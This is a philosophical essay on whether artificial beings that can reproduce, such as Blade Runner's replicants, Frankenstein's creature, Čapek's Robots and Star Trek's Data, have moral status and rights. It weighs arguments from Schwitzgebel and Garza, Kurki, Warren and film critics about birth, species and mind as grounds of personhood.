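# Moral status and rights of artificial beings that can reproduce: replicants, slavery and the threshold of personhood

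## Replicants, moral status and the three questions at issue

Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about which beings matter for their own sake and which may be property. Artificial beings are an unusual case because someone designed them, usually for a purpose, and may expect to own them. A created being, in the broadest sense, is any being, living or digital, that exists because someone designed and made it. Engineered organisms would qualify, as would robots and software if they counted as beings. One of the best-known examples is the fictional replicant.

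Replicants are the bioengineered workers of the films *Blade Runner* (1982) and *Blade Runner 2049* (2017). A company manufactures them as adults, and to the naked eye they look exactly like human beings. In the second film they do slave labour on Earth and in colonies beyond it, and special police officers kill those that go rogue. Everyone assumes that replicants cannot have children until K, a replicant who works as one of these officers, finds the remains of a replicant who died giving birth. His superior fears a war between replicants and humans and orders him to kill the child, while the head of the manufacturing company wants to learn how to breed workers. The birth is disturbing because this society distinguishes humans from replicants by whether they were born or manufactured. Ferrier's *Objects of Desire and Biopower in Blade Runner 2049* points out that K makes the same distinction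 when he equates having a soul with being born. By that standard the child counts as human although its mother does not, and since nobody designed the child, it is strictly speaking not a created being.

### Moral status and personhood

A being has moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner, but beating a dog wrongs the dog, even if the person beating it owns it. *Moral Status* traces the difference to interests, because things can go well or badly for a dog but not for a car or a painting.

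The words "for its own sake" exclude reasons to protect a being only for the benefit of others. On one reading of Kant, people should avoid cruelty to animals because it may teach them to mistreat humans. That reason protects animals without giving them any moral status. Similarly, a government might ban the torture of replicants purely to stop their handlers from becoming brutal, and the ban would not show whether replicants have moral status.

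Full moral status is the standing that an ordinary adult human has, and all who have it have it equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Ordinarily one may not kill such a being even to save several others, and the pleasure someone might take in killing it does not count as a reason to do so. If an extreme emergency overrides the protection, there is still something to regret. Researchers may need a justification for killing a rabbit in a medical experiment, but a far weaker one than for killing a human. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help beings with full moral status and to treat them fairly.

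Two details of the definition matter for replicants. First, being under someone's authority does not imply lower moral status. Most people think a seven-year-old has full moral status even though her parents can overrule her, so a replicant could need a guardian without being anyone's property. Second, it is unclear whether "full" means "highest". The encyclopedia's entry on grounds assumes that no status is higher than full moral status, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* leaves the point open. The question might matter if people engineered replicants to be stronger or cleverer than themselves.

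In ethics, a person is a being with full moral status, whatever its species. An alien who reasoned, made plans and dreaded death would be a person on many accounts, though not a human. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, notes that writers often use "moral person" more narrowly, for a being that can act on moral reasons. Infants are not persons in this narrower sense, because they cannot yet act on moral reasons, but most people would protect them as fully as any adult.

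Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse is sentient because it can feel pain, whereas a smoke alarm detects fire without feeling anything. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic items on whether artificial entities such as robots and software deserve moral consideration. Scholars seemed to invoke sentience or consciousness more often than other criteria, such as autonomy, rationality and moral reasoning. But they were mostly asking what qualifies a being for any moral consideration, rather than for the full rights of a human, which few people would give a mouse even if they accept that mice are sentient.

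Lawyers use "person" in another way. In Kurki's account, a natural person is a born human individual. This includes babies, although someone else has to administer their rights. A juristic person is an entity, such as a limited company or a state, to which lawmakers have given rights for practical reasons. A company can own property and sue, but its shareholders can dissolve it without being thought to have killed anyone. *Legal subject*, a glossary entry from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, states that a legal person need not be a moral person. Conversely, the law classed slaves, who were people, as property for most purposes, though Kurki points out that it counted them as persons when they were accused of a crime.

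Kurki lists several marks of legal personhood, one of which is that nobody can own the being. The formula for natural persons requires that they be both "born" and "human". A replicant made in a factory is not born, but its child is, so whether the child is a natural person depends on whether it is human.

### What "human" can mean

Asking how human a replicant must be before it deserves human rights risks confusing two senses of "human". *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, by the philosopher Mary Anne Warren (1973), distinguishes a genetic sense (a member of the species) from a moral sense (a full member of the moral community). Warren uses the distinction to criticise a familiar argument: it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, fetuses are innocent human beings, so it is wrong to kill fetuses. The first premise is self-evident only in the moral sense and the second is uncontroversial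 only in the genetic sense, so an argument that switches between the two does not prove its conclusion.

A replicant's owner could make the same mistake in the opposite direction by arguing that only humans have human rights, replicants are not human, and so replicants have no rights. Using Warren's moral sense of "human" throughout does not help, because if the word already means "having full rights", asking how human a being must be to have full rights is circular. The question needs a descriptive sense of "human", and at least three are in use.

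One is human biology, meaning genes, cells and descent. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe replicants as biologically almost indistinguishable from human beings, except by subtle tests. But being made of human tissue isn't enough for moral status, since a clipped fingernail is human tissue and has none. Schwitzgebel and Garza think a body matters to moral status only through its effects on a being's psychology and social relationships, so a being doesn't have to be biologically human at all. Someone who thinks that species membership confers status would require a being to be fully human, and would then have to decide whether an organism built in a factory from human-like parts belongs to the species.

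People may instead mean a humanlike mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza call an artificial intelligence "human-grade" if it has both humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. An article on *Blade Runner 2049* in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, similarly argues that beings with mental lives should be treated according to their psychological properties, whatever they look like and wherever their "hardware" came from. In this sense, a being can be more or less human, because minds vary by degree. Schwitzgebel and Garza chose the human standard partly for convenience, because people agree more readily that humans have rights than on why they have them. A mind quite unlike a human one might qualify for rights on other grounds.

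Another question is whether a being seems human to others. *Dehumanization* (2006), a review in social psychology, distinguishes two ways of denying humanness. People see others as animal-like when they deny them the traits that separate humans from animals, and as objects or automata when they deny them the traits that make up human nature. "Doll", one of the insults for replicants in the *Blade Runner* franchise, is an example of the second. *Human, or Less than Human?*, an article by psychologists in In-Mind, describes a similar distinction, reached by asking people to rate how human various personality traits were. The aim was to learn what people think humanness is, not what it really is.

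On this reading, a being must be human enough to convince observers, whose verdict can change even if the being does not. Such verdicts have often been wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have routinely denied moral status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. Still, Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that other people's opinions of a being could be one of the social facts that bear on its status, "though worryingly so".

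The senses of "human" are easy to tell apart in simpler cases. Human cells in a dish have only the biology, the visitor from another planet might have only the mind, and a good waxwork with a recorded voice has only the appearance. A replicant is human in nearly every sense. This makes replicants easy to sympathise with but a rather poor test, because a viewer who feels that K deserves better cannot easily tell which kind of humanness produced the feeling.

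### Manufacture, copying and reproduction

The word "replicant" comes from "replicating", the biological term for a cell copying itself. The name is slightly misleading, because the ordinary replicants of the films are built by a company and neither copy themselves nor breed.

Manufacture, copying and reproduction differ in what determines the new being's characteristics. In manufacture, the designer chooses them, along with how many beings to build. In copying, they come from the original, since the aim is to duplicate an existing being, perhaps with its memories. In reproduction, offspring differ from their parents and from one another in ways nobody has chosen. Ferrier draws a similar contrast between the "procreation" of replicants and their "reproduction". A manufacturer can also stop production by closing the factory, but a population that breeds may continue to grow without it.

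Copying could weaken a being's moral claims in a way that reproduction does not. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider the objection that artificial beings deserve less concern because they could be backed up or replaced. Suppose one being splits into five nearly identical ones, each with all the earlier memories, and somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later. That death does seem less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. Schwitzgebel and Garza mainly reply that makers could create artificial beings as unique and fragile as humans. A replicant's child would be such a being without any special effort, because it would not be a backup of anyone else.

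None of this shows that a being has to be born to have a mind, though K leans towards thinking so. Philosophy Now's *What it Means to be Human Blade Runner 2049* counters his view with materialism, the view that consciousness consists in physical processes in the brain. On most versions of materialism, a perfect replica of a human being would be conscious too. Some human beings may also come to fit partly into both categories, born and made. A child cloned from an adult's cell would have a copied genome, but would still start life as a baby without anyone else's memories.

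### The three questions and the evidence for them

May anyone own a created being? What property earns a being full rights? And does the ability to reproduce make a difference to either?

The questions are linked, but settling one does not always settle the next. If replicants have full moral status, owning them is wrong, because that status includes strong protection against being owned. If they have less, it remains open whether they may be owned. People own dogs, for example, and still owe them something. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory has to justify both which property gives a being moral status and how much of it the being needs, since sentience and intelligence come in degrees. On a threshold view, every being above a certain level has the same full status, while on a graded view status keeps rising with the capacity. Some beings may be impossible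 to place. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, uses "debatable personhood" for cases where a being may be a person or may fall far short of one.

Reproduction could matter in several ways. It might be one of the properties that give a being rights, or only a sign of some other property, such as human biology. Or it might leave the being's status unchanged but raise a new question about who, if anyone, has a claim on the offspring.

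Fiction, argument, law, surveys and laboratory work all bear on these questions, but they are evidence of different things. A film-maker can stipulate that a replicant suffers, which an investigator would have to discover, and then see whether the audience still accepts its enslavement. The audience's reaction may also depend on which details the screenwriter chooses to show. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that wide exposure to science fiction teaches people to care about how a being thinks, feels and deals with others, and to ignore what it is made of. They also warn that human moral intuitions may be unreliable about such beings because those intuitions developed in a world without them.

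The main argument in Schwitzgebel and Garza has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain it. The second is that there could be artificial intelligences that do not differ from humans in any relevant way. It follows that some possible artificial intelligences would deserve similar consideration to humans. The argument is valid, but it leaves open which differences are relevant and whether any actual artificial intelligence qualifies. Someone who thinks that birth is a relevant difference can accept the first premise and refuse to apply the second to anything manufactured.

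Statutes and judgments show what lawmakers and courts have allowed, which for long periods included owning people. Their relevance to the moral question depends on a dispute that Kurki takes from the legal scholar Ngaire Naffine. Her "realists" think the law should recognise persons who exist independently of it. Her "legalists" treat the legal person as a construct with no natural limits, so a ruling for or against replicants would reveal little about what replicants are. Surveys measure which beings people would protect, so they mostly concern whether a being seems human. Laboratory work can show which engineered organisms exist and what they can do, including whether they reproduce, but it cannot measure how much a capacity matters morally.

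The literature is also uneven. Of the items that Harris and Anthis reviewed, 28% had a lead author in philosophy or ethics, 17% in law and only 7% in psychology, and they found little empirical research. Their search terms were about robots, machines, artificial intelligence and simulations, so most of what they collected concerns devices and software. Arguments that depend on what a being thinks and feels are easy to apply to replicants, but those that depend on backup copies, or on doubts about whether a computer could be conscious, are harder to apply because a replicant is flesh and blood.

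## Created beings that reproduce in fiction, from Frankenstein to Blade Runner 2049

Writers imagined created beings of flesh and blood long before the *Blade Runner* films, and several of their plots depend on whether such beings can have offspring. These stories can serve as thought experiments about whether fertility matters to moral status. A philosopher would imagine two beings that differ only in whether they can have children, and then see whether they seem to deserve different treatment. Novelists and screenwriters rarely change only fertility. When a created being in a story becomes able to reproduce, it usually also falls in love or finds a human partner, and it can be hard to tell which change won the audience's sympathy.

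### A mate for Frankenstein's creature

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a created being with no owner and no work to do. Victor Frankenstein makes him and then rejects him. Midway through the novel, after murdering Victor's young brother, the creature demands that Victor make him a female of his own kind. In the 1818 text on Project Gutenberg, he demands this "as a right which you must not refuse".

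The creature is a murderer, but he argues his case well. He says that he is malicious because he is miserable, and miserable because every human shuns him. An equal's company would remove the cause, and they would live in the wilds of South America on acorns and berries. He also accuses Victor of a double standard, since Victor would not call it murder to push him into a crevasse and destroy "the work of your own hands". This is the closest he comes to discussing ownership, and he plainly rejects the idea that making someone gives you the right to destroy him. Victor is partly persuaded. He wonders whether a maker owes his creature whatever happiness he can provide, and agrees to build the female.

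In Orkney, with the work well advanced, Victor changes his mind about making the creature a female companion. He worries that she might be more vicious than the male, or that the two might loathe each other. She would probably be "a thinking and reasoning animal", and might refuse to keep a promise that the male made before she existed. Victor expects her to have a will of her own and treats that as a reason not to let her live. He then fears that the pair would have children, "a race of devils" who might threaten the survival of humanity. He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

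Victor's reasoning doesn't depend on the creature lacking moral status. He has already admitted that he owes the creature something, and the prospect of children doesn't remove that obligation. It means the obligation must be weighed against the interests of all future humans. How much those interests count against it depends on how likely the children are to be devils. Shelley gives Victor little evidence about this, because the only member of the species is a killer who blames his crimes on solitude. Victor doesn't consider that children who grew up with parents might turn out differently. He also doesn't consider making a female who could not conceive, although the creature had asked for companionship and said nothing about children.

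### Robots who cannot make Robots

Unlike Shelley's creature, who has no work, the Robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) exist only to work. Čapek wrote the play in Czech in 1920, and it brought the word "robot" into general use. His Robots are made from a substance, discovered by their inventor, old Rossum, that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry, so they are closer to replicants than to most later robots. Old Rossum wanted to make actual people, but his successor, an engineer known as young Rossum, wanted workers. He left out whatever did not contribute to work, including happiness, playing the piano and going for walks.

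The dispute over ownership appears briefly in the first act, when Helena Glory, a visitor who sympathises with the Robots, says her town council "bought" some as street-sweepers, then corrects herself to "engaged". Harry Domin, the factory's general manager, tells her that "bought" was right. He also says that Robots have no soul. When she asks how he knows, he asks whether she has ever seen the inside of one, and says there is not much in there, though all of it is in perfect order. His answer is poor because, although a simple interior might be evidence that a being cannot feel, he doesn't explain what a soul would look like.

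Later in Čapek's play, Helena wants the Robots to be more like people, and to please her Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, secretly alters the formula. He changes only a few hundred Robots, but they are enough to lead a revolt, and the Robots kill every human except a builder named Alquist. They have overlooked that they cannot breed and that Helena has destroyed the formula for making more. Even the best Robots wear out after about twenty years. Without the formula, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, the machines produce only "bloody chunks of meat". One of the Robot leaders lets Alquist cut him open in the hope of finding the secret of life.

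The play ends with two Robots, Primus and a female also called Helena. According to a plot summary on the blog A Medley of Potpourri (*Rossum's Universal Robots*, 2019), Alquist threatens to dissect each of them in turn, and each begs to be taken in the other's place. He decides that they are a new Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

Primus and Helena differ from Čapek's earlier Robots in two ways. They love each other, and they can apparently have children, or at least the biblical names Alquist gives them imply it. Their love is what convinces Alquist. He has seen no pregnancy, and the play ends before there could be one. A devoted but sterile couple would also have passed his test, and it would be odd to say that he could have gone ahead with dissecting them. The Robots' survival depends on fertility, but the scene gives no reason to think that their personhood does. Audiences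 tend to leave with the impression that the couple are people at last, although the sterile rebels had already shown fear, anger and a willingness to die for their kind.

### Data and the child he builds

Two episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* deal separately with questions that Čapek combines. Both concern Data, an android (a machine in human form) who serves as a Starfleet officer on the starship Enterprise. "The Measure of a Man", first aired in February 1989 (DeCandido, 2011, *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*), is about whether he is property. A scientist named Maddox wants to take him apart to build duplicates. Data doubts that Maddox can put him back together and resigns from Starfleet. According to Trekipedia's *The Measure of a Man*, Maddox then obtains a ruling, under a three-hundred-year-old law, that Data belongs to Starfleet and so cannot resign.

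At the hearing Commander Riker has to argue against his own colleague, Data. The blog Great Books Guy (2024) quotes Riker's case that Data is a collection of neural nets and algorithms, that a man wrote his software and built his hardware, "and now a man will shut it off". Riker then switches Data off in front of the court. This is powerful theatre, but it shows only that Data is a machine with a switch, which nobody disputed and which Captain Picard, defending Data, concedes. Anaesthetics can make humans unconscious too, so the fact that Data can be switched off does not show that he isn't a person.

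Data explains his refusal in dialogue transcribed in Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2015). He says that his maker added something unique to the universe and that he must protect his maker's dream. This is a reason to preserve Data for the sake of someone else's achievement, as one might preserve a painting, and it would weaken once Maddox had made a few hundred copies.

Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, gives Picard a better argument. She says that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do work that nobody else wanted, and that with an army of Datas no one would have to think about how they feel. Picard realises that she is talking about slavery, which Shapiro, a writer on the series, takes to be the real subject of the hearing. Guinan's argument depends on there being many Datas. They would be made by copying, and a duplicate would presumably have whatever status Data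 has, so the copies don't change what he is owed. But people might overlook it more easily, because they would know a single android by name as a colleague but see ten thousand as a labour force.

Picard wins, and the result still stands in "The Offspring", in which Data builds a second android, Lal, and treats her as his daughter. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek* rewatch (2012), school fails because she is too advanced for the younger children and not well enough socialised for the older ones, so Data sends her to work for Guinan, where she can watch people. Admiral Haftel then arrives to inspect her. He says he is concerned that the ship is the wrong environment and that Data may be holding her back, but he intends to take her whatever he finds. Picard does not think he can simply order Lal away from her father, because androids have rights that Picard himself helped to define.

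Data manufactured Lal and is also her parent. If making a being were enough to own it, he would own her, but neither he nor Picard talks that way. Haftel bases his claim on what is good for her. The dispute becomes one over guardianship, like those courts settle for human children, and no one's argument depends on Lal having been born. Data's claim to raise her follows from rights he already had before he made her.

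### Rachael's bones

In *Blade Runner 2049*, by contrast, many of the replicants hope that a child born to one of them will prove they have rights. The film opens with K killing Sapper Morton, an older replicant living quietly as a farmer. Before he dies, Morton asks K how it feels to kill his own kind and says K has never seen a miracle. K finds the dead mother's bones in a box under a tree on the farm, and only a serial number, visible under an electron microscope, identifies her as a replicant.

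The woman is Rachael, an experimental replicant from the first film who once believed she was human. She had run away with Rick Deckard, the police officer hunting replicants. According to Bright Lights Film Journal, Morton performed the caesarean section after which she died.

Lieutenant Joshi, K's superior, wants the child killed and all evidence of the birth destroyed. She says the world "is built on a wall that separates kind", and that telling either side there is no wall would bring a war or a slaughter. K hesitates because he has never killed anything that was born. When she asks what difference that makes, he answers, "To be born is to have a soul, I guess."

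Ferrier argues that this line commits K only to the claim that everyone who is born has a soul, not to the claim that anyone who was not born lacks one. K may believe something weaker, that a being who was not born might not have a soul, or probably does not. The distinction matters to the police because killing runaway replicants is easy to justify if they certainly have no souls. If they only might have none, every killing risks destroying a being with a soul, and Joshi and K would find their work much harder to defend.

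Joshi doesn't dispute K's principle, but she still wants the child dead. She tells him that he has been getting on fine without a soul. Being born therefore doesn't protect the child from her, although the secrecy of the order suggests that she could not defend the killing in public.

Ferrier explains why one birth would be so dangerous by drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who contrasted two forms of state power. Older sovereigns could kill their subjects or let them live. Modern governments also manage the births, deaths and health of whole populations, which Foucault called biopower. In Ferrier's account, humans live under the modern kind of power, while the police hold the older kind over replicants, and hold it more completely than any king did because a company created the replicants. If replicants could have children, they would become a population with its own history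 and future, and the state would have a duty to protect the lives of those who were born. Nobody could then take it for granted that replicants are slaves. They might even have an advantage over humans on a ruined planet, since their designers made them hardier, which is fairly close to what Victor Frankenstein feared.

This account explains Joshi's panic convincingly, but it is less convincing about what birth would achieve, because slaveholding societies ruled for centuries over people who had children without concluding that those people must be free. It also gives no reason to accept K's principle. Ferrier seems to agree on this last point, since he ends by asking what a soul could require beyond the memories and self-reflection that K already has.

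The film-makers also complicate the case by leaving open whether Deckard, the father of Rachael's child, is human. *Bright Lights Film Journal* describes the child as half human, which assumes that he is. But Niander Wallace, the head of the company that now makes replicants, hints to Deckard that somebody may have designed him too. If Deckard is human, viewers who think the child deserves human rights may think so because of her human father. She properly tests K's principle only if Deckard is a replicant, because both her parents would then be manufactured.

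### What Wallace wants and what the rebels want

Wallace wants to use the discovery to breed replicants, because he can manufacture only so many. In remarks quoted by the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he complains about this limit and claims that every leap of civilisation rested on a "disposable workforce", almost the phrase Guinan used as a warning. His experiments keep failing, however. In one scene he examines a newly made adult replicant, naked and shivering, finds that she is barren and stabs her in the abdomen.

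This scene is close to a controlled comparison, which the stories generally lack. The dead replicant was not born and could not have given birth. If either fact mattered much to her status, her killing should seem less serious than Rachael's death, and perhaps no worse than scrapping a faulty machine. Most people don't see it that way. The review in The Philosophers' Magazine singles it out as "particularly grotesque". One could object that viewers are only recoiling from the sight of a knife and a frightened woman. That objection has some force, but it applies equally to every other scene in which a replicant suffers.

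The rebels are replicants in hiding, many of them older models, led by Freysa. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of ideas about machines that reproduce, quotes her on what the child means: "If a baby can come from one of us, we are our own masters." Ferrier notes that the rebels expect the authorities to be unable to deny the child full rights. Freysa's claim is broader, because her "we" includes replicants who were not born and may never have children.

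Her sentence has at least two possible meanings. She may mean that a replicant's baby is evidence that replicants and humans are deeply alike, so what is true of humans is true of replicants. Or she may mean that replicants who can produce the next generation no longer depend on Wallace for their existence as a people. The second meaning makes the birth a source of power rather than proof, and it fits the words "our own masters" rather well.

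Sasha Geffen, in Real Life's *Immaculate Contraption*, is sceptical of both. Geffen argues that if replicants want to control how new replicants are created, they could take over Wallace's factory, and that it should worry them that their owner also wants more replicants he did not have to build. For Geffen, the difference must lie in what happens after the birth. Free parents could give a child real memories with no hidden purpose, whereas Wallace would raise captive children to be docile. Ferrier expects such children to be less obedient than their parents, because nobody would have programmed them. That depends on how replicants are made obedient, and on whether Wallace could do the same to a child. Rachael's daughter is not evidence either way, since Rachael belonged to a generation without built-in obedience.

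That daughter is Ana Stelline, who designs the false childhood memories that the company gives its replicants to keep them stable. She does not appear to know that her mother was a replicant, and other people treat her as human because they believe she is. Her birth has not freed anyone, including her. The film's only child of a replicant helps Wallace control his workforce, and she works in a sealed room that she cannot leave because her immune system is weak.

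### K's tests and K's mistake

After each mission, the police give K a baseline test, a rapid verbal drill that checks that his work has not traumatised him or made him emotional, because either might interfere with his obedience. The police in the first film used a different test, which measured emotional responses to tell replicants from humans, but K is already known to be a replicant.

The baseline test is hard to square with the official view that replicants have no inner lives, because its purpose makes sense only if K can be traumatised. Joshi might answer that the examiners are looking for unreliable behaviour and do not care what causes it. Even so, the department treats apparent feeling as a fault to correct rather than a reason to question the status of its replicant officers. Stephen Mulhall discusses the test alongside the film's talk of miracles and messiahs in his chapter of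 *Blade Runner 2049: A Philosophical Exploration*, edited by Timothy Shanahan and Paul Smart.

Meanwhile K begins to suspect that he is the missing child. He remembers a wooden toy horse carved with the same date that marks Rachael's grave, a memory he had assumed was an implant. His companion Joi, a hologram he bought from Wallace's company, tells him she always knew he was special and gives him a human name, Joe. He takes the memory to Stelline, who confirms that somebody really lived it. K flies into such a violent rage that the police arrest him, and they suspend him because he is no longer at his baseline.

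K has wrongly concluded that he is Rachael's child. The memory is real, but it is not his. The rebels tell him that Rachael's baby was a girl and that they falsified the records to suggest a boy. *Bright Lights Film Journal* describes him standing on a bridge in the rain, close to suicide, in front of a giant advertisement for Joi that offers for sale the affection he thought was his own. He then recalls Morton's remark about the miracle and decides to take Deckard to his daughter. He does, and dies of his wounds on the steps outside her workplace.

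### Is birth the mark of a person?

Critics disagree about whether *Blade Runner 2049* accepts the idea that birth makes a person. Geffen thinks the film-makers do accept it, and objects. The replicants in the 1982 film rebelled because they wanted longer lives, but those in the sequel stay docile until they hear about a pregnancy, even though they are self-aware and can suffer. Geffen asks why pain or boredom would not have been enough to make them rebel, and contrasts them with the artificial characters of *Ex Machina* and *Her*, who want freedom but have no interest in families. Geffen also notes that Rachael is dead and that no one ever asks whether she wanted the pregnancy, which other replicants revere as a miracle. Frankenstein's unfinished female had no say in the plans for her either.

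*The Philosophers' Magazine* offers a milder version of this reading. In the seventeenth century, John Locke defined a person as a self-aware being, one that can think of itself as itself, and most philosophers still start from something similar. The reviewer thinks the film challenges Locke's definition by making other things seem relevant, including how a being came to exist and whether it can reproduce. The review does not settle whether they actually are relevant.

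The opposite reading rests on the character K. In *What it Means to be Human*, Pötter argues that K had a soul all along, if "soul" means consciousness, and that he "did not need to be born" to have experiences of his own. *Bright Lights Film Journal* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its interpretation, K accepts at the end that he is an ordinary replicant, and any being deserves the same moral and political consideration, however it came into existence.

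The plot supports a good argument for this side that neither critic quite spells out. K's body and brain are the same throughout. Only his beliefs about where he came from change, first when he thinks he was born and then when he learns that he was not. He starts to disobey while he holds the false belief. If birth were what made a being capable of choosing its own ends, he should have remained a tool throughout. Instead, he makes his most independent choice after he learns the truth. Ferrier thinks that the film leaves some doubt about K's origins, which would weaken the argument, but the discovery that the baby was a girl is hard to explain away.

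This does not fully answer Geffen. A belief about birth woke K up, and he finally dies to reunite a father with his biological daughter, so he never stops treating the birth as sacred. Geffen and Pötter are also partly talking about different things. Geffen's essay is largely right about what motivates the replicants and what the film-makers find moving, whereas Pötter is making a claim about what replicants are. The replicants could be wrong about why they matter and still matter, and K's case suggests that this is roughly their situation. He shows that a manufactured being can do what persons do, but not that birth adds nothing, because the film-makers never weigh the life of someone born against the life of someone made.

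### Human faces

K's case persuades largely because a human actor, Ryan Gosling, plays him. Harrison Ford, who plays Deckard, said in 2001 that he had wanted the first film's audience to have one human being on screen they could form an emotional relationship with. But every replicant in both films also has the face and voice of a human actor, and people automatically read faces for signs of feeling. By the time K answers Joshi, the audience has watched a man think for some minutes and would find it hard to believe that he has no inner life.

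The casting therefore settles whether K is conscious, which would be an open question if replicants existed. Pötter mentions the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that has a complete human body and behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. A film about K and a film about K's zombie double would be identical. Pötter thinks K is conscious because he has a humanlike body and because feelings help such a body survive. These biological arguments would be just as strong if the film did not exist. Pötter adds that nothing proves K's consciousness better than watching his mind fade away, but the evidence for this is an actor's performance.

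In the published text of *R.U.R.*, Čapek directs the actors playing Robots to keep their faces expressionless and move with mechanical precision, except for those playing Primus, the Robot Helena and the typist Sulla, who should "convey a touch of humanity". Domin shows Sulla to Helena Glory as a specimen of the factory's finer work, but Glory greets her as she would any other typist. The audience is likely to side with Glory before anyone has offered a reason, because Sulla is described in the character notes as "a pathetic figure" and an actress will play her that way.

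In *Frankenstein*, Shelley makes the effect of the creature's appearance part of the plot. While the creature is speaking, Victor feels compassion and admits the justice of what he hears, but when he looks up and sees "the filthy mass that moved and talked", he feels horror. Readers of the novel don't see the creature, so they are better placed than Victor to judge the argument, though they never find out how they would react to meeting him. Replicants on screen, by contrast, are usually good-looking, and most of them say much less.

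Joi shows the difficulty most clearly. Ana de Armas gives her as much warmth as any character in the film, and when one of Wallace's agents destroys the device that holds her, she dies telling K that she loves him. Geffen describes her as appearing fully sentient. Yet she is a product whose advertisements promise "everything you want to hear", and Ferrier suspects that her apparent feelings reflect the wishes of whoever owns her. K's body is much like ours, which is some reason to think he feels what he seems to feel. Many viewers grieve for Joi even though her behaviour is the only evidence that she feels anything.

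## Which properties could ground full rights

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what a being needs in order to have full rights, and sympathy for K or Joi doesn't settle which is correct. One way to compare them is to apply each to an adult replicant, a newborn human and a mouse. Most people are confident that the newborn has full moral status and that the mouse does not. An account that contradicts either judgment needs a good explanation before anyone relies on it for replicants.

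### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument offers a way to compare these answers without choosing one. Its first premise is that unequal consideration requires a relevant difference, and they think denying this would make ethics arbitrary. They also pose a challenge, the Difference Test, which holds that anyone who wants to treat one kind of being better than another should be able to name a difference that justifies it. Anyone who cannot is open to suspicion of bias. People already use something like this test against racism and sexism. Ancestry and place of birth fail the test between humans, which is a problem for Joshi because her wall between humans and replicants rests on little else.

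The second premise is that some possible artificial intelligences do not differ from humans in any such way. A single possible case would make it true, so a critic has to show that every artificial being would lack something important, such as consciousness, free will or insight. Schwitzgebel and Garza trace these doubts to John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose, but point out that none of the three made so broad a claim. Lovelace was writing only about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, and Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand a language.

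Such doubts are even weaker when applied to replicants, because they are mostly about computers. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) quotes Watanabe, a contributor to a 1960 volume, who thought that a machine made of vacuum tubes and transistors obviously could not be conscious. Watanabe allowed that one made of protein might be, but said it would then no longer be a machine. It would be "a man-made animal", which is roughly what a replicant is.

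Schwitzgebel and Garza add a second argument. If surgeons replaced a damaged part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributed to her psychology in exactly the same way, she would presumably keep all her rights. If they could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, the result would be a wholly artificial being with the rights of a human. The argument assumes that consciousness survives every replacement, which someone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness would deny. This assumption is easier to accept if the new parts are living tissue grown in a factory.

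Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. Psychological properties include abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, and conscious states, such as pain. Social properties include being someone's child or a citizen of a country, even if nobody involved knows it. They also count the properties a being had in the past, will have in the future, or would have had in other circumstances, so their view can account for the moral status of someone with a brain injury.

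Besides appealing to science fiction, they observe that all the well-known modern secular theories of moral status rely only on such properties. This is not conclusive, because philosophers could share a mistake. They also consider two older objections. A follower of Aristotle might argue that artificial beings have a different purpose from humans, as replicants do if their purpose is whatever the company made them for. A religious believer might argue that God gave humans a higher status. They reply that a difference in purpose would not matter without a psychological or social difference, and that a god who ranked otherwise identical beings unequally would be morally deficient.

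If social properties can affect moral status, an owner could argue that being a company's product is a relevant social property. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that an artificial being might differ from humans in whom it owes its existence to, and deny that this lowers its status. They may well be right, but restricting the relevant properties to psychological and social ones doesn't establish it. They also need to explain which social properties matter.

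### Human species and human genes

On the simplest account, all members of the human species have full rights and nothing else does, so the newborn qualifies but the mouse does not. The replicant is the hard case because it has humanlike biology but no human ancestors. John Noonan, the opponent of abortion whom Warren criticises, counted anyone "conceived of human beings" as human. Nobody conceived K, so he does not qualify in that way, though a biologist who compared genomes might still classify him as human. The species account therefore cannot be applied to replicants until someone chooses a definition of the species, and it would be strange if K's right to life depended on that choice.

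The philosopher Peter Singer objects that favouring one's own species without a good reason is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar objection by imagining that some members of society were, unknown to themselves or their friends, put together from raw materials as infants. These people have the same minds and relationships as everyone else, so demoting them when the truth came out would be "a cruel moral mistake". Rachael, who once believed she was human, closely resembles them in the films, except that her makers built her as an adult.

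The best defense of the species account is that it protects every human, including those whose disabilities prevent them from ever reasoning or making plans. Accounts based on mental abilities have trouble doing this. But this is a reason to think that being human is enough for full rights, not that it is necessary. Someone could consistently protect all humans and also any replicant with a mind like K's.

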